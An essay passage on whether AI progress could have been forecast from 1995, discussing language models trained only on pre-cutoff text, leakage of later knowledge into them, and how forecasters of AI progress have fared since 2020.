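Hindsight can also bias the choice of trends. Anyone who lists trends today knows how each one turned out, and a list limited to computing leaves out industries that expected growth and didn't get it. New Space Economy (2026) discusses one such industry, the American market for commercial rocket launches, where official forecasts between 1995 and 2017 overestimated demand. *Past and Future* (Boll, Sloan and Solem) checked those forecasts against the launch figures for the same years. The Federal Aviation Administration,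 which issued the forecasts, is also responsible for promoting the industry. That is a reason to test its forecasts regularly, though it doesn't prove that the agency exaggerated on purpose.

No procedure can extend a curve that nobody had drawn by 1995, such as one relating a network's size to its error on photographs.

### Models that have read only old text

A newer approach is to train a language model only on text from before a chosen date. Unlike a historian, the model has no information about what happened later, so it could in principle be used to estimate what the evidence of the time made likely.

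The closest match to an observer in 1995 is *NoLBERT* (2025), a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995 and checked on text from 1996. Its training data also excludes older text because words change their meaning. For example, "running a program" meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. But NoLBERT belongs to the BERT family of models, which are built to represent text numerically for other programs and are poorly suited to answering open questions about the future.

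*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents conversational models built by finance researchers and describes their accuracy as a "conservative lower bound" on what was predictable. A model's success is evidence that an event was predictable, but it may fail only because it is weak. *DatedGPT* (2026) covers twelve small models, each trained on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. They predicted share prices from 61,000 news headlines and did well without having seen later text. Models whose training text included the period in question did better still, by 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of return per standard deviation, and this gap measures how much apparent foresight came from having already read about the outcome.

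Other models have much earlier training cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on text published before 1931. Its answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. For comparison, the talkie-lm project also offers a model of the same design, trained on modern text with the same compute.

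Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM, with 7 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913. They tested it on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 by measuring how much each description surprised it:

surprise = −log₂ P / n

*P* is the probability the model gives the description, and *n* is the description's length in bytes, roughly the number of characters. A model that gives each character one chance in four scores 2. Models trained on historical text scored higher on events after their cut-offs, while a modern model's score stayed fairly flat. Talkie's score rose most for events of the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off, according to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*.

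A model's surprise score for a description of an event is a better test of whether the model's cut-off holds than of whether the event was predictable. A description can score as surprising because it uses new words, even if the event itself was likely. Luo and colleagues took their events from Wikipedia's timelines, which include only events that happened and that somebody later thought important. A model that assigned a high probability to every event would do well on such a list. A test of foresight needs to pair each event with plausible alternatives that didn't happen.

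Later information gets into these models in several ways. Scanned books carry library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses, and one model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues report that talkie can name the American president of 1936, six years after its cut-off. Teaching a model to answer questions can also introduce later knowledge, because developers usually use examples written or graded by modern models. TypewriterLM's makers took every answer from a document published before 1913 and allowed only words found in that document, plus a few common ones such as "the". But a modern model wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people then checked them for later knowledge.

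A question can also give away most of the answer, for example by asking a model trained only on text up to 1995 whether many-layered networks trained on graphics chips will transform AI. A fairer test would draw its questions from 1995 documents and ask about neural networks alongside expert systems, support vector machines and other approaches. Even then, the model would have only published information. Luu recalls that in 2012 quite a few people at Google independently wanted the company to bet heavily on deep learning, but much of what made it seem obvious to them was inside the company.

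### How have forecasts of AI done since 2020?

The cleanest test is to write down a forecast and check it later. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, running to 2050. He promises to leave the original unedited and score it every year (Brooks, 2019), though he does the scoring himself.

Since 2020 there have been enough recorded forecasts to compare how well different groups predicted AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers the 18 months up to October 2026. The general public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and Todd thinks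 one could have corrected for this by assuming that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

Some of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result formally. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

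People did better on the wider economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected little effect on output and employment by now, and they were right.

Forecasts based on trends also came out too low when forecasters chose the wrong trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last. Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new one continued. He also admits to misreading the logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is the same step as a rise from 10 to 20, so steady progress brings larger and larger gains in percentage points. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it predicted.

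Forecasts of general AI have changed too, though most can't be scored yet. In one large survey of researchers, the median date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two rounds a year apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. We can infer from a revised forecast that people were surprised, but not whether the new date is more accurate.

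Even the data for extending current trends are sparser than they look on a graph. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined the public record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026 to see how training compute relates to time horizon. The time horizon, measured by the independent evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Compute estimates exist for 43 of the systems and time horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both. Companies with closed models seldom disclose their training compute, and none of the open models in the sample has a METR measurement. Costa also found that 73 per cent of the quantitative results in his collection came from METR's programme, so any flaw in its tasks would affect most of the evidence.

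The tests also change. Costa compared seven systems on the old and new versions of METR's test and found a slope of 1.206 on logarithmic scales. At that slope, a horizon that doubled every six months on the old version would double about every five months on the new one, with no change in the systems. With so few systems, the true slope could be anywhere from about 1.02 to 1.39. He concludes that a forecast date depends on which test the forecaster used and how the results were joined, not that forecasting is impossible.

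The record since 2020 is fairly good evidence that expert opinion alone is a poor guide to a fast-growing technology, and that people are slow to believe a trend that has just steepened. It is much weaker evidence about forecasting in 1995. Forecasters in 2025 knew that large neural networks worked and had years of scores to extrapolate, so they mainly had to judge the speed of progress, while a forecaster in 1995 had to judge whether the method would work at all on difficult problems. People also began collecting AI forecasts in large numbers because AI was already advancing quickly. If they had started in 1995 with the industries that looked promising then, they would also have collected the launch forecasts, which were wrong in the opposite direction.
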